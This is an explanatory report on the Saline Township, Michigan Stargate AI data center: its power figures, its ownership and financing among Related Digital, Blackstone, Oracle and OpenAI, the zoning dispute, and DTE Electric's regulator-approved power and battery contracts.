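# The Saline Township data center in the OpenAI and Oracle computing buildout

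## How OpenAI rents computing power, and how it is measured

The Saline Township data center is an artificial intelligence campus under construction in Washtenaw County, Michigan, southwest of Detroit. Related Digital, a property developer, is putting up the buildings. Oracle, the database and cloud-computing company, will install and run the computers, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, will use them. The developers call the campus The Barn, after a red barn they are preserving at the entrance. It is also called Stargate Michigan because it is one site of Stargate, a $500 billion program in which OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and others are building AI data centers across the United States.

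Published figures for how much Saline adds to that program range from 974 to 1,383 megawatts, and all of them can be right because they count different things. The answer also depends on whose capacity it is, since one party owns the buildings, another will own the chips, and a third will use them.

### The campus and its work

The Graham Sustainability Institute's *Data Center Guidebook* (2026) defines a data center as any room or facility that houses information technology. Most data centers keep websites running, stream video, or run software for banks and hospitals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry with satellite images and permits, reserves the term "AI data center" for one or more neighboring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run chips specialized for AI. Developers use these sites to experiment on models, train them (the long calculation that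 sets a model's internal numbers), and run the finished models for users. Training and running models both take a great deal of arithmetic, so a company like OpenAI wants many chips. OpenAI argued in *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) that more computing power gives it better models and that better infrastructure lowers the cost of serving them.

Related Companies' *OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announce Stargate data center site in Michigan* describes three single-story halls of 550,000 square feet each on 250 acres. Together the halls will cover 1.65 million square feet, or about 38 acres, which is less than a sixth of the developed land. The whole property is 575 acres, according to *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* by Pitcock (2025), an Oracle senior vice president, who wrote that the land outside the 250 acres would stay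 as farmland, wetland, woodland and open space. The credit-rating agency KBRA (2026) counts four buildings, a "Core" and three "Compute" buildings, while the partners' announcements mention three.

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. Saline will instead circulate the same liquid in a closed loop between the machines and air-cooled equipment, so the operator fills the system once. The companies compare the site's water use to that of an office building. Closed-loop cooling uses less water but more electricity than evaporative cooling, which affects how to interpret the site's size.

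### Why gigawatts, and which gigawatts

The industry compares AI data centers by the electricity they can draw. Floor area is a poor guide because chips become denser every year, and owners seldom publish how many chips they have. Power can be estimated from utility contracts, air-quality permits, and satellite photos of cooling equipment. It is also in short supply. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a million American homes.

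Companies can state the figure in two ways, and they do not always say which they are using. *IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, including the AI chips, their servers, and the switches that connect the servers. *Facility power* is what the entire site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI divides facility power by IT power and calls the ratio peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Where Epoch has no better evidence, its *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon, which build unusually efficient sites, and 1.4 for everyone else.

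The difference between IT power and facility power matters when comparing Saline with the Stargate campus that the developer Vantage is building in Shackelford County, Texas. Vantage gives its campus's size as 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the whole site will need about 2 GW, allowing for hot Texas summers and closed-loop cooling. It also lists Saline at 1.4 GW, but that is facility power. The two developers' headline numbers therefore make the campuses look equal, although the Texas one is about 40% bigger.

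The distinction between IT power and facility power also explains most of the disagreement about Saline's size. OpenAI calls it a 1 GW campus. KBRA described a 974 MW campus when it assessed the debt on the buildings. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved electricity for a load of 1,383 MW, according to its *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* projects 988 MW of IT power. The regulator's figure must be facility power, because it covers everything the utility will supply. The other three make sense as IT power, exact or rounded.

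The four figures are not all independent measurements. Dividing 1,383 MW by Epoch's standard ratio of 1.4 gives 988 MW, so Epoch evidently worked backward from the electricity contract. KBRA's 974 MW is a more useful check, if it refers to IT power, and it is within 2% of Epoch's figure. That agreement is reassuring because Epoch's estimates are often much rougher. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would be as large as the whole gap between IT power and facility power.

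Even IT power is more than the AI chips themselves use. For a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 to cover the rest of each server, by 1.14 for switches and other equipment between servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and losses. The whole site therefore needs about 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips. If Saline had those systems, about 570 MW of its 1,383 MW would go to the AI chips, about 300 MW to the rest of the servers, about 120 MW to the equipment between servers, and nearly 400 MW to cooling, lighting and losses.

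These figures are all maximum rates of power use. Data centers often draw less because some machines are idle or need maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that average use is typically 60–80% of capacity, which for Saline would mean about 830 to 1,100 MW of facility power. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

### From electricity to computing

Two sites with equal power can do very different amounts of work, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. Epoch also gives a site's size in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023 on. Its specified speed is about 2 quadrillion (1.979 × 10¹⁵) operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that suits AI training. A site's size in H100-equivalents is the combined specified speed of its chips, in the same format, divided by that of one H100. Epoch projects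 5.70 × 10²¹ operations a second for Saline, which equals 2.88 million H100-equivalents.

Saline will hold fewer than 2.88 million chips, because that figure is in H100-equivalents and each newer chip counts as several H100s. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate campus, the builder Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. Eight such buildings would hold 400,000 chips, which Epoch counts as 1.0 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Epoch expects Saline to have only slightly more power than Abilene but almost three times the computing capacity, because Saline's machines will arrive later.

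I would be wrong to call that a measurement.

The 2.88 million figure is based on the site's power and Epoch's assumption about how efficient chips will be by the end of 2028, when Epoch expects the campus to be complete. Nobody has published an order for the chips. The unit also measures theoretical peak performance in one number format, and a model answering users' questions may well run in another. Because the site has no computers yet, power is the more certain of the two measures.

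### Who owns what, and who owes whom

OpenAI will own neither the buildings nor the machines. The land and buildings belong to RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, a company that exists only for this project. A joint venture between Related Digital and Blackstone owns the company, according to the law firm Paul Hastings (2026), which announced the company's bonds. Blackstone's part comes from affiliated investment funds, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Related Digital.

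An Oracle subsidiary, Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, has leased the entire campus under four "triple-net" leases, which require the tenant to pay the property's taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. The parent company, Oracle Corporation, guarantees the leases, so it has to pay if the subsidiary does not. Once the developer hands over a building, Oracle installs the computers and operates them for OpenAI, its customer.

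The computers cost more than the buildings and wear out much sooner. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that chips and networking would add $30–40 billion to the project's $16 billion cost (Planet Detroit, 2026). Oracle therefore carries the risk that the machines age before it recovers their cost, while the landlord has a building that could house other machines.

Once the campus is finished, OpenAI would pay Oracle for computing. Oracle would pay for the machines, electricity and staff, and would owe rent to the property company. The property company would use the rent to pay the investors who hold its $14 billion of bonds, including funds run by the bond manager PIMCO. Anything left after the property company's costs would belong to Related Digital and the Blackstone funds. Quartz traced these payments and pointed out that Oracle's rent repays the debt, although Oracle is not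 the borrower.

OpenAI owes money to Oracle, not to the bondholders. If OpenAI paid late or not at all, Oracle would still owe the rent, so the bondholders would be affected only if Oracle became unable to pay as a result. They would then have a claim on the data center property, but presumably not on the chips inside, which belong to Oracle.

DTE Electric, the Detroit-area utility owned by DTE Energy, supplies the site's electricity under a separate contract with another Oracle subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures LLC. When DTE Electric (2025) applied for approval of the contract, it expected Green Chile Ventures to lease and operate the site as well, but by May 2026 KBRA was naming Oracle America Cloud Services as the tenant. Either way, Oracle is responsible for the power bill. The Michigan Public Service Commission has ordered DTE to absorb the loss if Green Chile Ventures fails to pay, and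 not pass it on to other customers.

In June 2026 Oracle said that the first buildings were on schedule for delivery to Oracle, which means that the developer would hand over a finished building. OpenAI cannot use that building until Oracle has installed the chips and got them working. Capacity may therefore be planned, funded for construction, or received by the customer with working chips, and only the last of these adds to OpenAI's computing power.

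### Where SoftBank takes Oracle's place

Epoch AI's April 2026 survey covers seven American Stargate sites. Based on 2025 announcements, Epoch expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank to own it at the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. OpenAI is the user at all seven.

In Milam County, the SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy is building the campus and will operate it. It also plans to fund new generation and storage for most of the electricity. At Saline, Related Digital, Blackstone, Oracle and DTE divide this work. The Lordstown site is mainly a factory for AI servers and data center equipment, a joint venture between SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn. Epoch doubts that the data center there will exceed 0.3 GW.

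The computing may be much the same for OpenAI wherever it comes from, but the financial exposure differs. The partners count Saline toward the 4.5 GW of capacity that Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop together, so Oracle is responsible for buying its machines. If Oracle ran short of cash, the halls at Saline could be left without chips, even with the buildings finished and the power connected. The machines in Milam County would depend on SoftBank's money.

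## January to October 2025: the Stargate plan and the addition of Saline Township

OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate on January 21, 2025, as a new company that would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Under this original plan, SoftBank would take financial responsibility for all of Stargate. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI would have operational responsibility and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Oracle would also help build and operate the computers, and work had already started in Texas.

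OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published in July, describes the January pledge as $500 billion for 10 GW, although the written announcement from January gives no figure in gigawatts. OpenAI then raised its running total twice more before the end of October.

| Date in 2025 | What was new | Capacity stated | Money stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | The Stargate company | None in the written announcement; 10 GW in later ones | $500 billion over four years |
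| July 22 | The contract with Oracle | 4.5 GW, or over 5 GW with Abilene | None at first; over $300 billion by September |
| September 23 | Five more sites | Nearly 7 GW in total | Over $400 billion over three years |
| October 30 | Saline Township | Over 8 GW in total | Over $450 billion over three years |

The last column includes both investment totals and a contract value. OpenAI describes the $400 billion and $450 billion as investment, and both are running totals toward the original $500 billion. The $300 billion is the approximate value of OpenAI's contract with Oracle, so it is mostly money that OpenAI will pay to use computers. Adding it to the investment total would count the same machines twice, once when Oracle buys them and again when OpenAI pays to use them.

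In January, Stargate was a company with named shareholders. By July, OpenAI was using the name for its whole "AI infrastructure platform", which included foreign investment in American infrastructure and its data center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Some of the growth in the total may therefore come from this wider definition.

All these totals are planned capacity. In September OpenAI wrote that it was on a clear path to "securing" the full 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. It must have meant that it would have sites and partners by then, because Abilene, the only new campus it described as running, was still under construction.

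### Why OpenAI looked beyond Microsoft

Until January 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft (2025) said it was replacing this with a right of first refusal, which lets it supply new capacity before OpenAI goes to another provider. It also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and for training models. Other parts of the partnership were to stay in force through 2030, including the requirement that OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, run only on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

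OpenAI seems to have wanted this freedom because it was short of computing power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in a Reddit question-and-answer session in October 2024 that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources also said that OpenAI wanted the Oracle contract to relieve shortages that had slowed its work on new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*.

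The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a public complaint and a secondhand account. But it fits OpenAI's next step, which was to buy more from Microsoft as well, since a customer that was simply unhappy with its supplier would probably have moved work away. In January, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure and said that its use of Azure would keep growing. Microsoft was one of Stargate's first technology partners, and in July OpenAI wrote that Microsoft would continue to provide cloud services, including through Stargate. The two companies signed another agreement on October 28, two days before the Saline announcement, which OpenAI (2025) presented as strengthening the partnership. Under a later amendment, Microsoft is still OpenAI's "primary cloud partner".

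It is less clear how Microsoft's right of first refusal applied to the Oracle contract. Microsoft may have declined to supply the 4.5 GW, or it may have considered the contract part of the extra capacity it had already approved. OpenAI did not explain this when it announced the contract.

### The 4.5-gigawatt contract

Oracle probably disclosed the sale before either company named the buyer. In a regulatory filing on June 30, 2025, its chief executive at the time, Safra Catz, wrote that Oracle had signed several large cloud agreements, including one that should bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, suggested OpenAI as the most likely customer.

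On July 22 OpenAI announced that it and Oracle would develop 4.5 GW of data center capacity in the United States. This was in addition to Abilene, where Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia GB200 racks in June and OpenAI was already running early workloads. Together, Abilene and the new capacity would exceed 5 GW and run more than 2 million chips. OpenAI gave no price, locations or delivery dates, but said it now expected to exceed the January commitment. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts of data center capacity* (2025), the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Stargate had scaled back its near-term plans. Both accounts could be true, since a program can fall behind on its first buildings while signing contracts for many more.

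The Journal first reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $30 billion a year. In September it reported a total of $300 billion over five years, beginning in 2027, and SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote on September 10 that OpenAI had confirmed an agreement of that size. The companies gave their own figure in a joint release on September 23. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites* (2025), which reproduces the release and lists Oracle as an issuer, describes an agreement for "up to" 4.5 GW and a partnership exceeding $300 billion over the next five years.

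These versions differ on capacity, dates and total payments, all of which affect what OpenAI owes. In July the companies had agreed to develop 4.5 GW, but by September 4.5 GW was the maximum. "The next five years", written in September 2025, would end in 2030, whereas a five-year contract beginning in 2027 would run to about 2032. Payments of $30 billion a year for five years would come to $150 billion, half the reported total. The most likely explanation for the gap in payments is that they rise as Oracle delivers more capacity, and Catz's "more than $30 billion" describes an early year. It is also possible that the companies enlarged the deal over the summer. Their announcements do not include a payment schedule or terms for late delivery or cancellation.

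The headline figures of $300 billion for 4.5 GW imply that OpenAI would pay Oracle roughly $67 billion per gigawatt over the five years, or about $13 billion a year. A one-gigawatt campus such as Saline would bring Oracle that much revenue if every site cost OpenAI the same, but the costs may well differ because the sites will open at different times and with different chips.

### What Oracle gained

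Spread evenly over five years, the $300 billion contract would bring Oracle $60 billion a year, roughly doubling its revenue. Oracle was already taking in about $60 billion a year, based on its total revenue of $14.9 billion in the quarter that ended on August 31, 2025. Only $3.3 billion of that quarter's revenue came from cloud infrastructure, the part of the company that rents out computers.

On September 9, Oracle reported $455 billion in remaining performance obligations (RPO), contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. In Oracle's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Catz told investors that the figure had risen by $317 billion in one quarter, and named OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and AMD among the customers that had signed significant contracts. Most of the increase came from OpenAI, according to the Journal's sources. Oracle's shares rose by more than 42% at one point the next day.

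Oracle told investors to expect $144 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue within five years. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* calculated that this would make the business about the size of Google Cloud by fiscal 2030. The forecast was far above what Morningstar's analysts had expected, and they added that Oracle would have to spend more on data centers to reach it.

That spending is the weak point in Oracle's side of the deal, because Oracle has to pay for the machines before it can earn any of the future revenue counted in RPO. If the whole $300 billion was in the September figure, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of everything Oracle's customers had contracted to pay. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that the commitment far exceeded OpenAI's revenue. Nolan (2025), in *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'...*, described how quickly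 excitement over Oracle's shares gave way to worry about a bubble. In November 2026 Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the contract.

### The sites announced under the contract

The contract's size was public two months before any list of its sites. On September 23 OpenAI (2025) announced five sites, which it and its partners had chosen from more than 300 proposals in over 30 states. Three were Oracle's and fell under the July contract: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and a Midwestern site that OpenAI did not yet name. The other two, Lordstown and Milam County, were SoftBank's, and OpenAI expected them to reach 1.5 GW within 18 months.

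Alongside the three Oracle sites, OpenAI listed a 600 MW expansion near Abilene that it called only "potential". Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported the expansion as part of the announcement, but the partners later dropped it.

The unnamed Midwest site was Port Washington, Wisconsin, not Saline. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reported that the site would be named later. On October 22, OpenAI added a note to its September post placing the site in Wisconsin, and a joint release from OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers (2025) identified it as Port Washington, north of Milwaukee. The two campuses are easy to confuse because both are Midwestern sites of about a gigawatt for Oracle and OpenAI, and the companies announced them eight days apart. Vantage is developing Port Washington,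 while Related Digital is developing Saline.

By the end of October, OpenAI and Oracle had publicly assigned four campuses to the 4.5 GW: Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Port Washington and Saline Township. The original Abilene campus did not count toward that total because the July contract was for additional capacity.

It is less clear whether the contract needed all four. OpenAI wrote in September that the three new Oracle sites and the Abilene expansion could deliver over 5.5 GW, already a gigawatt more than the contract called for, and Saline added to that. The partners may have wanted spare capacity in case a site failed, and the fate of the Abilene expansion suggests that this would have been sensible.

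The surplus could also come from comparing IT power with facility power. In its October release, Vantage put the combined IT capacity of Oracle's Stargate campuses at over 4.5 GW. OpenAI did not specify in September which measure its 5.5 GW figure used. If it was facility power, dividing it by the ratios of 1.2 and 1.4 that Epoch AI uses gives roughly 3.9 to 4.6 GW of IT power. Most or all of the surplus would then disappear, and Saline might have been necessary to fill the order.

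OpenAI's running totals do not settle the matter because they are inconsistent. The Oracle sites at over 5.5 GW, SoftBank's at 1.5 GW and the original Abilene campus at 1.2 GW add up to more than 8 GW. Yet OpenAI gave its September total as nearly 7 GW and said that this included both Abilene and the CoreWeave projects. If OpenAI counted only the 4.5 GW under contract and ignored any extra capacity at the Oracle sites, the sum would be 7.2 GW before CoreWeave, which is close to its figure. But Saline was part of that 4.5 GW, so it should have added nothing in October, when the total rose to over 8 GW.

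The contract with Oracle stayed at 4.5 GW, and Saline became a site for part of that capacity. The October increase was therefore not a new order for a gigawatt of computing.

### What the companies announced on October 30

OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced plans to develop the Saline campus, with more than a gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) and the joint release that Related Companies published place it within the 4.5 GW partnership.

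Related Digital, which had the most clearly defined role, would develop the campus "exclusively for Oracle", with the Detroit firm Walbridge as general contractor. Oracle's role was less specific. An executive said the company would work with Related Digital to expand Oracle's cloud capacity. OpenAI made no measurable commitment to Saline beyond making it a Stargate site. Anything OpenAI owes for the campus comes from its July contract with Oracle, and neither announcement mentions a minimum purchase at Saline or how long OpenAI would use the campus.

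The partners also promised Michigan that DTE would supply all the electricity from existing resources and a new battery installation, which the project would pay for. OpenAI added that the project, not local customers, would pay for any grid upgrades. Related Digital and Oracle expected to create more than 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 elsewhere in the county, and the partners projected more than 2,500 union construction jobs. The announcements include no penalty for missing these forecasts.

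The companies did not disclose the exact amount of the investment in the campus that day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025). The Michigan Governor's Office, in *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025), called it the largest investment in Michigan's history but gave its size only as "multi-billion-dollar". The joint release attributes the funding to a consortium of unnamed private investors and financial institutions.

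OpenAI's planned investment rose from over $400 billion in September to over $450 billion with Saline, which suggests a cost of about $50 billion for the site. That agrees well with later figures of $16 billion for the project and $30–40 billion for chips and networking, or $46–56 billion altogether. The agreement may be partly luck, since both investment totals were rounded minimums and the capacity totals from the same two announcements are hard to reconcile.

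The partners gave no completion date either, saying only that they expected construction to start in early 2026. But the week before, Vantage had announced an investment of more than $15 billion in Port Washington and completion in 2028. Saline may have been at an earlier stage, with less of its financing settled.

The announcements also omit the model and number of chips. The only published count for the contract, from July, is more than 2 million chips in more than 5 GW, or roughly 400,000 per gigawatt. Saline could hold fewer per gigawatt if its chips each draw more power, as newer ones tend to. The partners did not specify whether "more than a gigawatt" meant IT power or facility power.

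The partners did not divide the 4.5 GW among the sites, so outsiders could not calculate how much of OpenAI's $300 billion depended on Saline or tell whether Oracle could make up the capacity elsewhere if the campus was late. A delay was a real possibility because the developer had been in a zoning dispute with the township and the early 2026 start still depended on the Michigan Public Service Commission's approval.

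## From autumn 2025: permission to build and a supply of electricity

Related Digital needed Saline Township's permission to build on farmland, and DTE needed state approval to supply the campus with electricity. The township refused at first, then settled a lawsuit. State regulators approved the power contracts in December 2025, but Michigan's attorney general has asked a court to overturn their decision.

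### The rezoning dispute

In September 2025 the township board voted against rezoning the land. The landowners and Related Digital sued, and the board agreed to a settlement, according to Planet Detroit (2025). On October 31, DTE told regulators that its customer had every local approval it needed to start building.

Oracle later listed what the area would receive. Pitcock promised more than $14 million for emergency services, farmland preservation, township buildings and parks, plus at least $1.6 million a year in tax revenue for the township and $8 million a year for local schools. The developers would also put 47.5 acres into a conservation easement and keep the buildings at least 75 feet from the road. Pitcock did not say which of these benefits the settlement requires and which would come from any large taxable building. The $14 million is less than a thousandth of the project's $16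 billion cost, but it is a large sum for a township of 2,400 people.

Local opposition continued after the settlement. *Michigan AI Data Center Project Sparks Debate Over Farmland Protection* (Coster and Volcovici, 2026) described cranes at work in July 2026 while residents still objected to the effects on water, the power grid and the township's rural character. By then much of the legal fight had moved to the electricity contracts. The Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC), which reviews those contracts, has no authority over where a data center goes or how much water it uses.

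### What Oracle's subsidiary agreed to pay

DTE and Oracle's subsidiary Green Chile Ventures signed two contracts on October 22, 2025, one for electricity and one for batteries. The electricity contract uses D11, DTE's existing rate for large customers, and adds stricter terms.

| Term | Standard D11 service | Saline contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years for a new large customer | About 19 years, to February 28, 2045 |
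| Minimum demand billed | 50–60% | 80% of contracted load |
| Charge for leaving early | None stated | Up to 10 years of minimum payments |

Demand was to begin in January 2027 and reach the full 1,383 MW by December 2027. Green Chile can delay that schedule by up to 12 months in total, but it cannot reduce the final load. It can also extend the contract twice, by ten years each time.

The 80% minimum applies to demand charges, which pay for the capacity DTE keeps available, and not to charges for the electricity itself. At the rates in force when DTE applied, the minimum comes to $19.03 million a month, or about $230 million a year. The customer would owe that sum even if the campus were idle, but would then owe nothing for fuel.

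DTE Electric published a month-by-month schedule of exit charges. Leaving in May 2029 would cost $1.94 billion. The charge falls each month until late 2035, when it settles at 24 months of minimum payments, or $457 million. It stays there until the last two years of the contract and then declines to zero.

These dates matter because OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly lasts only about five years from 2027. If OpenAI left at the end of 2032, Oracle would have to find another customer for the campus or close it and pay an exit charge of about $1.12 billion.

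### Is the campus a quarter of DTE's peak?

*Saline Township data center*, from the public radio network Michigan Public, put the campus at about 25% of DTE's current peak capacity. Insurance Journal's *Michigan Regulators Approve State's First Hyperscale Data Center* (2025) said it would increase DTE's electric load by 25%. These claims differ because peak demand is the most power that customers draw at one time, while load can also mean the energy they use over a year.

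DTE's application does not give the utility's own peak demand, so the claim can only be checked by working backward:

- If 1,383 MW is 25% of the peak, the peak is 1,383 ÷ 0.25 = 5,532 MW.
- If the campus's expected use of 10.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year is 25% of annual sales, those sales are 10.9 ÷ 0.25 = 43.6 TWh, an average of about 4,980 MW.

Both can hardly be true, because DTE's average load would then be 90% of its peak, which is far too steady for a utility with more than a million customers, many of them households. A utility's average load is more often 50–60% of its peak. On that assumption, sales of 43.6 TWh imply a peak of roughly 8,300 to 10,000 MW, and the campus would equal about 14–17% of that peak.

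The 25% figure therefore probably refers to energy. DTE's estimate that the campus would bear about 18% of the utility's total costs supports this reading, since a 25% increase in energy sales would make the campus a fifth of the new total. Either way, the load exceeds the output of DTE's 1,150 MW Blue Water gas plant, which the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) described as the newest in the state.

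The 10.9 TWh figure may be too high. DTE said it assumed the campus would draw 88.5% of its maximum on average, but the exact figure in its testimony works out to 90% of 1,383 MW. Epoch AI's usual range for data centers is 60–80%. Lower use would reduce both the fuel DTE needs and the revenue it collects.

### Why DTE is building batteries

DTE told the MPSC that its existing resources would not provide enough capacity in every season to serve Saline. The regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), requires utilities to hold more capacity than they expect to need at peak. DTE chose batteries because it could build them in time and because MISO counts nearly all of their rated power toward that requirement. For summer 2030, MISO expected to count 96% of a battery's rated power, compared with about 11% for wind and 5% for solar.

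The second contract lets DTE build or hire up to 1,383 MW of storage beyond the 780 MW it had already planned. Green Chile pays the full cost of each project over 15 years and receives the net income the batteries earn in MISO's markets. It cannot choose to end this contract, and if it defaults, it owes everything DTE has not yet recovered.

The first three battery projects are in Branch, Montcalm and Gratiot counties and total 332 MW, or 24% of the contracted capacity. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) approved them on March 27, 2026, and DTE expected all three to operate by the second quarter of 2027. They cost $14.40 per kilowatt per month. If the remaining batteries cost the same, all of them together would cost about $239 million a year before market income, slightly more than the minimum payments for electricity service.

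A shortage of batteries could also delay OpenAI's computing power. If the storage contract ends, changes or is not approved, DTE and Green Chile must negotiate a new schedule or a way for Green Chile to pay for other supplies. If they cannot agree, DTE alone decides how much power it can deliver, and Green Chile must accept that schedule or leave and pay any exit charge it owes.

Batteries store electricity but do not generate it. DTE expects to spend more on fuel and purchased power, and it says it will not delay the retirement of its Monroe power plant to serve the campus. It will also need more renewable energy, because Michigan law requires utilities to cover 60% of their retail sales with renewable energy credits from 2035. DTE calculated how much solar power Saline would require if solar met the whole obligation:

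10,903,572 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours × 60% ÷ 23% = 3,247 MW

The 23% is a solar farm's average output as a share of its maximum. DTE has not committed to building that much. It left the choice of new generation to its next long-term resource plan, due in December 2026.

### The conditions on the MPSC's approval

The MPSC approved both contracts on December 18, 2025, about seven weeks after DTE applied. It did so without a contested case, the formal procedure in which other parties can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The Michigan Public Service Commission announced several protections for DTE's other customers, and the order contains others:

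- DTE is responsible for any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile.
- Green Chile's payments must at least cover the cost of serving it, including generation, transmission and distribution.
- If a shortage forces DTE to cut off customers, it must reduce or interrupt the campus's supply first.
- DTE's next renewable energy plan must compare its needs with and without the campus. It must also examine how to share any extra cost fairly, without a flat charge on every meter.
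- DTE must make the same comparison in its long-term resource and clean energy plans, and show how the campus affects the capacity it has to hold for MISO.
- In its next energy-saving plan, DTE must calculate the extra cost of meeting the state's savings target with the campus included, and design surcharges that keep this cost off other customers.
- DTE must report the campus's power demand every quarter and Green Chile's finances every year. It must also report each year on the promised savings for other customers, but it may file that report under seal.
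- Within 90 days, DTE had to propose a standard rate for very large customers. In its next general rate case it must propose an administrative fee for future data centers.

The first three conditions could directly shift costs or blackouts away from other customers. Most of the others require DTE to produce analyses that the MPSC can use in later cases. The new standard rate will not apply to Saline.

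The first condition is also in some doubt. The MPSC said in its announcement that approval depended on DTE accepting responsibility for unrecovered costs. According to the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club's *Brief of Appellants* (2026), the order only "specifically cautions" DTE that it will bear them. The three groups argue that a caution is not a condition and that its legal effect is unclear. The order's wording governs, since the MPSC notes that its announcement does not replace the order.

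### Can anyone check that other customers are protected?

Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, represents utility customers in cases before the MPSC. She asked for a contested case a few days after DTE applied. The public versions of the contracts are heavily redacted, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2025) argued that nobody could assess the conditions or how the MPSC would enforce them without seeing the full text. Nessel also wanted to test DTE's claim that rates would not rise and check whether the collateral and exit charges would be enough if Oracle's subsidiary went bankrupt or left.

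The MPSC replied that its staff had audited the application and seen the complete contracts. The three environmental groups say that staff did this review through a read-only website run by DTE. DTE's analysis of the savings was on the same site, so staff could not work through its formulas in the original software. Neither the full contracts nor that analysis entered the official record, so a court cannot examine them.

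DTE's main reply is that a large new customer makes electricity cheaper for everyone else by sharing the fixed costs of the system. The MPSC accepted this and cited DTE's estimate of about $300 million in net benefits. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reported the figure as an annual saving, and Oracle expected savings to reach that level by 2029–2030. According to the groups' brief, DTE's own projection for the full contract starts near zero in 2026, approaches $300 million in 2029 and begins to fall in 2030.

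Oracle went further when Pitcock wrote that it would pay for new transmission lines and an on-site substation, as well as all the campus's energy and batteries. According to DTE's testimony, however, the landlord will pay $40 million of the substation's cost of about $300 million, and DTE plans to recover the other $260 million through its general rates. DTE's customers will share the cost of another $200 million in transmission upgrades through a surcharge. As a customer, Oracle will pay only part of each cost.

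The public figures allow a partial check of DTE's case. DTE expects the substation and transmission work to add about $65 million a year to its costs at first. Green Chile's minimum payments of $230 million a year are more than three times that amount. Other customers therefore look well protected from these two costs once the campus reaches its full contracted load, even if it then uses little power.

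The cost of renewable energy is much harder to check because DTE's estimate of the savings assumes about 1,800 MW of new solar power, but DTE gave no price for it. The cost of fuel is also uncertain, because Green Chile will pay the same fuel surcharge as other customers even though its demand may raise market prices for everyone. DTE says its estimate includes the additional fuel and purchased power, but without the calculations, outsiders cannot tell whether it included enough.

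Nessel's objection about timing is also reasonable. The MPSC had told DTE to confirm that other customers would not cover the cost of serving the campus. In its acceptance letter of January 15, 2026, DTE instead promised that "the aggregate revenues generated by the customer" would cover those costs. Nessel argued that this would let other customers subsidize the campus in its early years, as long as Oracle's payments caught up by 2045. The MPSC answered that the wording did not change or endanger its cost allocations, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026).

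Businesses that buy electricity from other suppliers and pay DTE only to deliver it may pay more even if DTE's forecast is right. A table that DTE filed shows delivery charges for customers other than the data center rising by almost $40 million in the first year, with savings on generation more than offsetting the increase. These businesses would get the increase without the savings. That is a problem for the MPSC's decision because state law lets the commission skip a hearing only if a change will not increase the cost of service to customers.

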